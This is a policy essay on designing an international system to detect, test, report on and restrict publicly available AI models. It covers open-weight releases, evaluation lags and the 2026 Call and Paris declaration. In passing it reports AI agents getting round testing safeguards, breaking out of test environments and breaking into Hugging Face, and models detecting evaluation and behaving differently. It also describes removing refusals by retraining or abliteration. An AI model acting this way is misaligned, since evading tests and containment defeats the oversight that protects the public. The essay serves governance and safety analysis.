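# Designing an international system to find, test and restrict publicly available AI models

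## What the system would watch, and the four things it would do

An international monitoring system for publicly available AI models would be a permanent body, or several bodies following common rules, that finds newly released models, tests them independently of the companies that made them, publishes what it finds and restricts access to models it judges dangerous. No such system exists as of December 2026. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already do some of the testing. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) reports that signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish-Norwegian call for an institution that could convene states when models cross thresholds of ability.

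The system would watch publicly accessible models, meaning models that any member of the public can use. Some are closed models, which the developer keeps on its own or rented computers and customers send requests to over the internet. Others are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. An altered or further trained version of a downloaded model is a derivative, and it also counts as publicly accessible once its maker publishes it. A single release can belong to more than one category. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is both a paid service on the company's cloud and a free download from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that stores and distributes models), as Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes.

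### What weights are, and why their release is final

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, step by step until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. The weights determine how much each part of an input counts towards the output, and they hold the result of a very expensive training process (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights.

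To publish a model on a hub, a developer opens an account and creates a repository, which is a public folder with its own address. The developer uploads the weights, usually in many large files, along with a small file that records the model's internal layout, a licence and a written description. Anyone can then download the model and run it with free software, on rented servers or, if the model is small enough, on a personal computer. They can also train the weights on new data and upload the result to a repository of their own.

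Every download is a complete working copy that needs no connection to the developer. Deleting the original folder therefore stops new downloads from that address but doesn't affect existing copies. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes this as the lack of a "kill switch". Developers of closed models have one, because they can change the model or end the service for everyone at once, or block a single customer.

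The same difference applies to safeguards, the training or filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Filters that run on the developer's servers are not included when someone downloads the weights. The downloader can also remove the refusals trained into the model by training it further, with what Özcan and colleagues judge to be minimal cost and effort. Licences are a weak substitute for these safeguards. Ergo's licence, which is typical, permits modification and redistribution subject to an acceptable use policy. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although Meta's licence forbade it.

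"Open-weight" releases also disclose less than "open-source" ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A monitor that downloads the weights therefore cannot tell from them what the model learned, and has to find out by giving the model tasks.

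### Detection, testing, reporting, restriction

Detection means noticing that a new model exists and establishing exactly what it is. For an open-weight model, the record should include the publisher, the places that offer the model, any older model it derives from, and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the files that changes if a single weight changes. For a closed model, the monitor can record only a name, a version number and a date, and must trust the developer to keep the three matched. Nobody could examine every model on the hubs in depth, so detection also needs screening, a quick first test that picks the models worth a full evaluation.

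Testers measure what an identified version of a model can do and which requests it will carry out. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. They also depend on the test harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and records the results. Testers must therefore report the conditions along with the score. Bello gives an example of the problem that arises without them. Researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had passed a "red line" for copying themselves, but Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. A ministry that received only these two conclusions could not tell which to trust.

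Reporting turns a test result into a threat report, a published finding that a named model, or a use of it, poses a stated danger. A software company needs the technical detail early enough to repair its product, while a hub or a regulator needs a list of the files and services concerned and a justification it can defend. The technical detail may also help an attacker. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) raises this problem for records of AI incidents and misuse, and it is more serious for a report that describes a tested method of misuse.

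Restriction covers any measure that limits who can obtain or use a model, from a login requirement to a legal ban. The monitor could impose few of these measures itself, because developers control closed services, hubs control their folders, cloud companies control rented servers, and states control the law. Whoever removes files would have to send their fingerprints to the monitor so that it can look for new uploads of the same files.

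### One release, followed through

Suppose a company in a country without a testing institute publishes a 300-billion-parameter model on a Tuesday, as a download and as a paid service. A program that checks the hub every hour finds the folder, computes the fingerprint and flags the model for its size. On Wednesday, the model scores close to the best closed models on a short screening set of hacking and biology tasks, so it goes forward for full evaluation.

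By Friday, other users have uploaded compressed copies that run on a single workstation, and one has uploaded a derivative that no longer refuses any request. The evaluators now have several versions to test instead of one. After three weeks, they find that the model can break into a common brand of office router when given a tool for running code. They warn the manufacturer privately, wait for a fix, and then publish their findings.

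The company adds a filter to its paid service the same evening, and it applies to every customer from then on. The hub takes down the original folder and any exact copies. The derivatives have different weights and therefore different fingerprints, so staff must trace them by testing them or by reading their descriptions, and some uploaders never named the parent model. A second hub, in another jurisdiction, declines to act, and everyone who downloaded the files during those three weeks still has them.

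The timings are invented, but the difficulty does not depend on them. A system that watches public models can find an open-weight model only after its release, when restriction can reduce the number of new users but can no longer remove every copy. For such a model, the system's most valuable output may be the early warning to the router's manufacturer. For a closed version of the same model, restriction can achieve nearly everything the system's designers would hope for.

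### Why one test is not enough

A closed model can change while its name stays the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists three dated versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from April, June and September 2025, with scores of 140.7, 140.4 and 143.4 on its index of general ability. The margins of error overlap, so the scores do not prove that ability changed, but a test of the April version still does not cover the September one. Safeguards can change too. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, about ten weeks after launching it. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the company says the new version blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests. Testers would have to run their tests again to find out whether it also lets more harmful requests through.

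People adapt open-weight models in large numbers, including across borders. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's own figures, puts the number of derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone at more than 170,000. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), drawing on an earlier Hugging Face report, finds that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that US organisations released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Many of those adaptations only compressed a model or fitted it to particular chips. But Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while training it for something else, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

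A model can also become more capable without being modified. Stein and colleagues note that combining a system with other tools can extend its abilities unpredictably, so a test result from January may no longer hold in June if someone has written a better harness. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a short test may miss a rare dangerous response. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a CAISI publication, add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, and so may behave differently elsewhere. They conclude that testers need to repeat their work after release. Their report concerns deployed systems, whose operators can watch real traffic, but an outside monitor would have much less information.

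### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models determines how much warning the system can give. If tests show that a public closed model has a dangerous ability, governments and software makers have roughly the length of that lag before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best available models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date when the best available model was not significantly better. The gap is the average time back to that date. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the gap is six months. Epoch says the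 true gap may be larger still because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

Other measurements give similar results. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found the leading open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag looks longer for hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October estimate of six to seven months, while AISI's July figure was four to seven months.

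Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leads Raschka's index, and Amazon's Ergo is the leading US model. Moonshot and the French company Mistral both released weights for new flagship models in November, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports. Amazon (2026) published a comparison at Ergo's launch, based mostly on its own test runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on two public tests, one of software engineering (DeepSWE) and one of scientific work (Terminal-Bench Science), and on a private set drawn from Amazon's businesses.

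| Model | Developer, country | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 67.3 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 56.6 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
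| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | OpenAI, US | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |

Amazon has an interest in the result, and its private tasks may suit its own model. Even so, how the best open-weight model compares with the closed ones depends heavily on the test. It beats both closed models on DeepSWE, but it solves about half as many of the scientific tasks as GPT-6 Astra and trails by more than 20 points on the private tasks. This fits Epoch's caution about public benchmarks. A monitor that screened models on one popular test could easily misjudge which ones deserve a full evaluation.

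Some intervals are shorter than the average. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score, which leaves a group of states little time to reach an agreement. The spread also extends beyond organisations with large servers. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best performance of any model within a year or less.

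### What lies outside the system

This proposal is easily confused with hardware inspection, which would look for the chips, data centres and power supplies needed to train a large model. Inspection could give warning before a model exists, but it measures the inputs to training rather than the model's abilities. The EU's AI Act also relies on an input when it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under that threshold, and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5's ability score is within two points of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation by a more speculative estimate. A monitor that looked only for training runs above the threshold would have missed both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5.

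The other related approach is testing inside laboratories before release, which AISI and CAISI already do to some extent under voluntary agreements. It has a large advantage over anything that starts at publication, because the developer can still withhold the weights. But it requires the developer's consent, which a monitor doesn't need once the weights are public. Stein and colleagues also warn that voluntary schemes may get most of their information from the companies most willing to talk.

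The system can test closed models less freely, because it has to use the public service with its filters and cannot easily tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, according to TecAdmin, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations that pass a verification programme or buy a particular security product. Tests of Fable, the public version, would understate what those customers can do with Mythos.

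Private use of open-weight models is even harder to observe. Stein and colleagues point out that people can run them on their own machines, where no hosting company holds records of use. If a criminal group trains a derivative and never uploads it, the monitor can't find it on a hub.

The system's largest blind spot would be models that developers never release. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that it attributed to an internal model. Outsiders could read the manuscripts but had no access to the model. Bello also cites a September paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, who warn that companies will first use systems that automate AI research internally, possibly "without external visibility". If they are right, the first model to cross a serious threshold may do so months before any public monitor could test it. Governments have also given up some ways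 of learning about such models sooner. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained above a set amount of computing power, and China's final rules of 2023 exempted unreleased systems that the draft had covered.

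## Proposals for an international body, and what governments have agreed to

Between 2023 and 2026, academics, officials and the heads of AI companies proposed about ten designs for a body that could do part of this work. Most cover testing or reporting. Hardly any include a way to find new models, and only a few would give the body power over a model it judges dangerous. Governments have since signed two joint statements with similar aims, but neither creates an institution.

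### Bodies that would inform governments

The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York institute, published a plan for a Global AI Observatory in 2023. It based the plan on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess research for governments and leave the decisions to them. The observatory would keep a database of AI incidents and a register of the most important AI systems, and publish regular reports. It would have no authority over companies or states. The register would help with detection, but it would depend on people submitting entries, and a hobbyist who uploads a derivative to a hub has little reason to submit one.

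Four other bodies proposed in 2023 would have narrower roles. A Commission on Frontier AI, also based on the IPCC, would seek scientific agreement on the risks and benefits of frontier models, the most capable ones. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they do. It would resemble the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the International Atomic Energy Agency. A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring states and companies together to build advanced AI and share access to it. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and access to advanced models to work on technical protections.

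The commission would have little research on advanced AI to assess, because scientists have done little. The UN now has a comparable body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. All 193 member states met in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes, and the panel supplied its first report for that session. But the panel assesses research that others have done, so a government that wanted to know whether a model released last week can write working attack code would still need someone to run the tests.

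A US agency came closer to planning a monitor specifically for open-weight models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended that officials collect and evaluate evidence about the models' risks, and act if the risks grew serious enough, if necessary by limiting access. This plan covers more of the four functions than any of the international designs from 2023, but it has the narrowest reach, since a US limit on a Chinese model would not bind a hub in China.

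### Bodies that would license or certify

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants an authority that could block the release of an AI model. In a November 2026 interview with the Guardian, he compared it to the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, a company would have to give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that the model does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*. Hinton's example was thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. He argued that suing the makers after release was the wrong way to find out about the harm.

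It is unclear whether Hinton means this authority to be national or international. Tom's Guide takes him to mean a US federal agency, while Libnanews' *AI*, a Lebanese account of the same interview, describes an international one. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports that he also supports the Finnish-led call for common standards between governments, so he may well want both.

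For open-weight models, a licence has the same advantage as any other check before release, but licensing them is less like licensing drugs than it seems. A drug trial tests one substance on patients with one illness, and doctors know in advance which outcomes to count. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test, and Libnanews points out that a model that only produces text poses different risks from the same model with tools to act on a computer. The authority would also have to decide whether derivatives need their own licences. Licensing every derivative would overwhelm any agency, even if it dealt only with those of Alibaba's Qwen models. But exempting them all would let a user take a licensed model, train away its refusals and publish the result legally.

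Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed an international body that would set minimum standards and certify the jurisdictions whose regulation meets them, leaving national regulators to deal with individual companies. To put pressure on uncertified states, certified ones would limit AI-related imports from them and could also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to them. A state might have to adopt both trade rules to be certified itself. The scheme borrows from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that purely national and regional rules will fall short without this kind of coordination.

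Trade limits have less effect on free downloads than on most other things. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but weights cross borders as ordinary internet traffic, usually without a sale. The certificate would still give a government a reason to regulate the developers and hubs on its own territory, since the country would otherwise lose trade. That reason is stronger the more the country needs from the certified group. A small exporter would probably comply quickly, but China and the United States, whose models matter most, could each refuse for a long time despite the lost trade.

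Two further proposals give companies a larger role. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a US-led standards body that would work closely with "the international democratic community", which leaves out China. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls the offer self-serving but advises governments to build on it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a domestic regulator similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms police their own industry. Under Bessent's plan, AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Developers know their models better than anyone else, but if they helped write the rules of the monitor that tests their rivals, foreign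 governments would have good reason to doubt its reports.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which is separate from the Carnegie Council, had already argued that no single global body could handle all this, citing the variety of the problems, the number of actors and the state of world politics. It expected overlapping institutions to emerge instead, and the proposed designs roughly fit that expectation.

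| Design | Functions it covers | Who would run it | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Observatory | Some detection, through a register; reporting | An international observatory | None |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Reporting on the state of research | An international expert panel | None |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Standards for testing, perhaps checks on compliance | Member states | Whatever its members grant |
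| Frontier AI Collaborative | None directly | States and companies together | Only over models it builds |
| AI Safety Project | Research that could improve testing | Researchers with access to advanced models | None |
| NTIA plan | Evidence gathering, evaluation, possible restriction | The US government | Limits on access under US law |
| Certification of jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | Checks on national regulators; indirect restriction | An international body and its member states | Trade limits on uncertified states |
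| Hinton's authority | Review of companies' evidence; restriction | An independent authority | Refusal of release |
| Hassabis's standards body | Standards for testing | The US, with other democracies | Undefined |
| Bessent's regulator | Safety reviews | A US agency with industry influence | Undefined |

None of these bodies would search the hubs for new releases, although of the four functions this one needs the fewest resources and the least agreement between states. The designers mostly had a few large companies in mind, such as OpenAI, whose launches are easy to notice without a search. The gap matters more for open-weight models, because a user no regulator has heard of can release a dangerous version.

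### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the first of the two joint statements on 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly met in New York. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is about a page long and refers to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computers. The best known of these was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

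The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can obtain trusted evaluations. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

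The Call sets no thresholds, founds no agency and creates no global testing regime, so governments would have to negotiate all of these later, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Some newspapers made the Call sound firmer than it is. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged binding measures. They did ask for mandatory testing, but they asked companies, which cannot bind their competitors. Only a law could do that, and the signatories did not promise to pass one.

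The thresholds will be difficult to use for open-weight models. If states met only after an open-weight model had crossed a threshold, people would already have downloaded it. If a closed model had triggered the meeting instead, states would have had about two months to prepare for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The institution would therefore need to base its trigger on the best closed models, and someone would have to measure them continuously. The Call leaves the future institution to decide which models should trigger a meeting and who should measure them.

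Counts of the signatories vary because the list stayed open. The list that the Finnish president's office published on 21 September has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, as both the president and the prime minister signed for Finland. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By early November Portfolio counted Finland and 32 others, compared with 29 countries in Bello's count.

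The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the Call's signatories in September. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained Singapore's signature by saying that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards require cooperation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and repeated its request for an institution.

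Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He told the news agency AWP that he sees the problem as a loss of control over companies rather than over a technology. He argued that the EU and the US could instead enforce existing European law and laws against hacking straight away, and that the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon change their behaviour, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

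Spielkamp is probably right about speed. His remedy, enforcing existing law against large companies, works best when they have offices, customers and money in Europe or the United States, as most developers of closed models do. It is much less effective against a developer elsewhere that only gives files away, or an anonymous user who uploads a derivative. Even with that enforcement, somebody would still have to find and test their models.

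### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Bessent. The United States did not sign the resulting text, however. The French presidency calls it the Paris Call (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), while the Dutch government published it as a declaration. The French presidency presents it as the first such declaration to include commitments by AI companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

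The official lists of who signed differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names the leaders of nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but included a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. The nine states on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so Dutch officials may have counted everyone present. The six states on both lists are certain. The United Kingdom's signature would matter a good deal, because AISI belongs to it.

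#### Common evaluation and a shared repository

Policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would include shared technical standards and test methods, and would pay particular attention to hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. The signatories see a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government testing bodies, in making results comparable.

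They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. This is the most useful clause for an international monitor. Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, got conflicting results when they tested whether models could copy themselves. If both had filed their harness, prompts and number of attempts in one format, an outside expert could have compared the two set-ups within a day or so.

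The repository's usefulness will depend on who decides what counts as sensitive, and the declaration contains no rule for that. A working attack method clearly should stay out. But a developer, or a government that wants to protect a national company, might also call an embarrassing score sensitive. The signatories named no host or deadline for the repository. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement had no timetable or penalties either.

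#### What developers promised

Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing arrangements, so a company could refuse an evaluator and still claim to have kept its commitment. The commitment to build shutdown mechanisms has fewer conditions and covers training and internal use as well as services offered to the public. However, it applies only to model operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies.

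In a separate clause, developers "acknowledge the risk" of people removing or circumventing safeguards, and specifically mention abliteration. This involves finding the internal pattern that accompanies a model's refusals and editing the weights to suppress it, which takes far less work than retraining the model. The developers also recognise the importance of addressing this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight models for research, innovation and safety.

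They make no further commitments on the subject, either to test a model with its refusals removed before publishing it or to take down copies that others have altered in this way. That is a missed opportunity, because Hugging Face and Mistral both signed. Mistral, which releases open weights, could have promised to run such tests on its own models, and Hugging Face could have promised to label or remove the altered copies on its hub. Still, governments and open-weight developers have now described the problem together in writing, and a later agreement can build on that.

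#### Alerts

The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and they call rapid alert systems "essential". They want to build on existing arrangements for cybersecurity incidents. They also see value in common incident categories and in timely reports among governments, among companies and between the two. The reports would cover serious hacking and control incidents, and early signs of serious harm.

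The language on how governments would cooperate is much weaker. The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". There is no office to receive an alert, no deadline for sending one and no list of people who must receive it. In the previous section's hypothetical router case, evaluators would have to work out for themselves whom to call. In a firmer part of the clause, policymakers commit to offering secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who report systemic risks on reasonable grounds. Those channels could bring in information about unreleased models that no outside test would produce.

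#### The criticism that it lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the signatories agreed on no shared limits to risk. Without such limits, evaluators could find that a model gives real help with a biological weapon and publish the result in the agreed format, and no signatory would have to act on it.

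Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, approves of the declaration's contents but expects its voluntary standards to fail unless regulators follow them up. Such standards have not worked before, he told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* raises the same doubt about enforcement.

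The declaration's signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. This adds little in countries that already have binding standards and a regulator to enforce them, and in countries that have neither, there is nothing to comply with. Libnanews reports that Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That flexibility presumably allowed countries with such different rules to take part, but it means that enforceable requirements have to come from national law. For American companies, they would have to come from the federal government, and the administration does not want to impose them.

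### How far Washington will go

President Donald Trump rejects international regulation of AI and prefers to let companies regulate themselves, citing the race with China, as Portfolio reports. His administration does let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government review, under a testing programme that goes back to an executive order he signed in June 2026. Work on the programme sped up after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in software, and again after several companies' models broke out of their test environments.

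The Straits Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials told leading US companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that this programme would not cover open-weight models, including those of the companies' Chinese rivals. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" to play and that the administration wants to support American versions of it. He also argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of going through the process.

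The decision was a setback for Amodei, who wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones, so it would gain commercially from such a rule, though that doesn't make the safety argument wrong. Others in the industry favor open models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, maintains that open weights help AI development and strengthen its security. He also has a commercial interest, because people who run open-weight models need chips. Some officials have still considered restricting open-weight models. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of acquiring banned Nvidia chips and extracting data from American models to train its own.

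The exemption matters less in practice than it first appears to. A voluntary programme could never have compelled Moonshot to hand over a model early, and CAISI can download the weights on the day of release, like anyone else. But the US government has given up the chance to ask for earlier access, and the expectation that American open-weight developers would agree. For a model like Ergo, a bad test result could have kept the weights private only before release.

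#### The dispute over AISI's access

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and justified this by saying "Because they're American companies".

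Anthropic appears to have gone along with this. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. It offered the model only to a group of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access. Neither company would comment on the request. Bloomberg reported that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

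The American position has a reasonable security argument behind it. A model that finds unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, and every extra organisation with access adds some risk of a leak. But Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world, and it belongs to a close ally. If Washington can delay AISI's tests with a request, an international body with less money and members less closely allied with the United States should not expect early access to American models. AISI also has no legal right to the models, because its agreements with the companies are voluntary.

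The request covered models not yet available to the public. Once a company offers a closed model to customers, AISI can subscribe like anyone else, but it gets only the filtered version.

#### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China both refuse a multilateral institution but have been willing to talk to each other. On 20 September their economic officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns, as The Jakarta Post reports, and pledged further talks on AI safety. After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met a few days later, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose next exchange was due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

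GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy institute in Geneva, had argued in July that the major powers were beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks despite their rivalry over chips and trade. The September announcements support that view. But an incident channel is meant for use after something has gone wrong. One government could use it to report a threat to the other, which would be valuable if a Chinese open-weight model turned out to threaten American power stations, or the reverse. Neither side could use it to check the other's tests, and the rest of the world would not hear what passed through it.

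### Whether a body without the two powers is worth having

American and Chinese companies made seven of the eight models in Amazon's comparison, and Mistral made the other. An institution that neither country joined would therefore mostly test models made outside its members' territory. It would have no authority over those developers, and their governments could deny it access to closed models, as the United States did with AISI. CeSIA's textbook on AI safety points out that strict rules in one group of countries do not stop developers elsewhere from releasing a model that affects everyone, and that countries may compete by lowering their standards. It quotes James Cleverly, then British foreign secretary, who defended inviting China to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park by arguing that Britain could not protect its public while excluding a leading AI nation.

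Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) that a framework for AI cannot be a European project, an American instrument or an alliance against China, and that countries at the frontier, middle powers and developing economies all need a voice in it. This concern about legitimacy also applies to threat reports. If a body of European and Commonwealth states announced that a popular Chinese model was dangerous, Moonshot or Alibaba could dismiss the finding as trade policy, and many governments that depend on cheap Chinese models would be inclined to agree. Hassabis's proposal for a group of democracies has the same weakness.

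Those who would go ahead anyway can point out that nobody needs China's permission to test a Chinese open-weight model. A laboratory in Helsinki or Singapore can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, remove its refusals to test what it can do, and publish the results. Closed models are harder to test, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration even though the US government did not. These companies have customers in the signatory countries, which could eventually make independent testing a condition of doing business there. Google and Meta did not sign, so the group reaches only some American companies.

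A smaller body would also help countries that cannot test models themselves. Most states have no equivalent of AISI, and for them an assessment from a group without the United States and China is clearly better than none. The signatories of the Call evidently had such countries in mind when they asked for trusted evaluation in every region. Spielkamp warns that a global agreement takes years, which is a reason to enforce existing law, but an equally good reason for willing states to begin without the unwilling ones.

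Much of the disagreement disappears when the body's functions are considered separately. The absence of China and the United States would hardly affect detection, since hubs are public websites. The body could still test open-weight models almost as well after release, but it could test only the public versions of closed models. It could also report its findings, though people would trust them less. The body could reduce this distrust by publishing enough of its methods for Chinese and American laboratories to repeat the tests. Restriction would be affected most. Members could act against hubs and services on their own territory, but a hub in a non-member state could keep offering the same files, and people in member states could easily reach it.

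So a smaller body without the power to restrict models is worth having if early warnings are useful on their own. Warnings about software weaknesses clearly are, because a manufacturer that hears of the danger can repair its product whether or not anyone removes the model. Warnings about biological weapons are less clearly useful. There is no quick repair, a public warning may draw attention to the model, and governments take a long time to introduce measures that would help, such as stricter checks on orders of dangerous materials. The body might therefore do better to begin with hacking, where software companies can act on its findings.

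Membership could change. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wants to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. In November he offered AISI's expertise for the effort.

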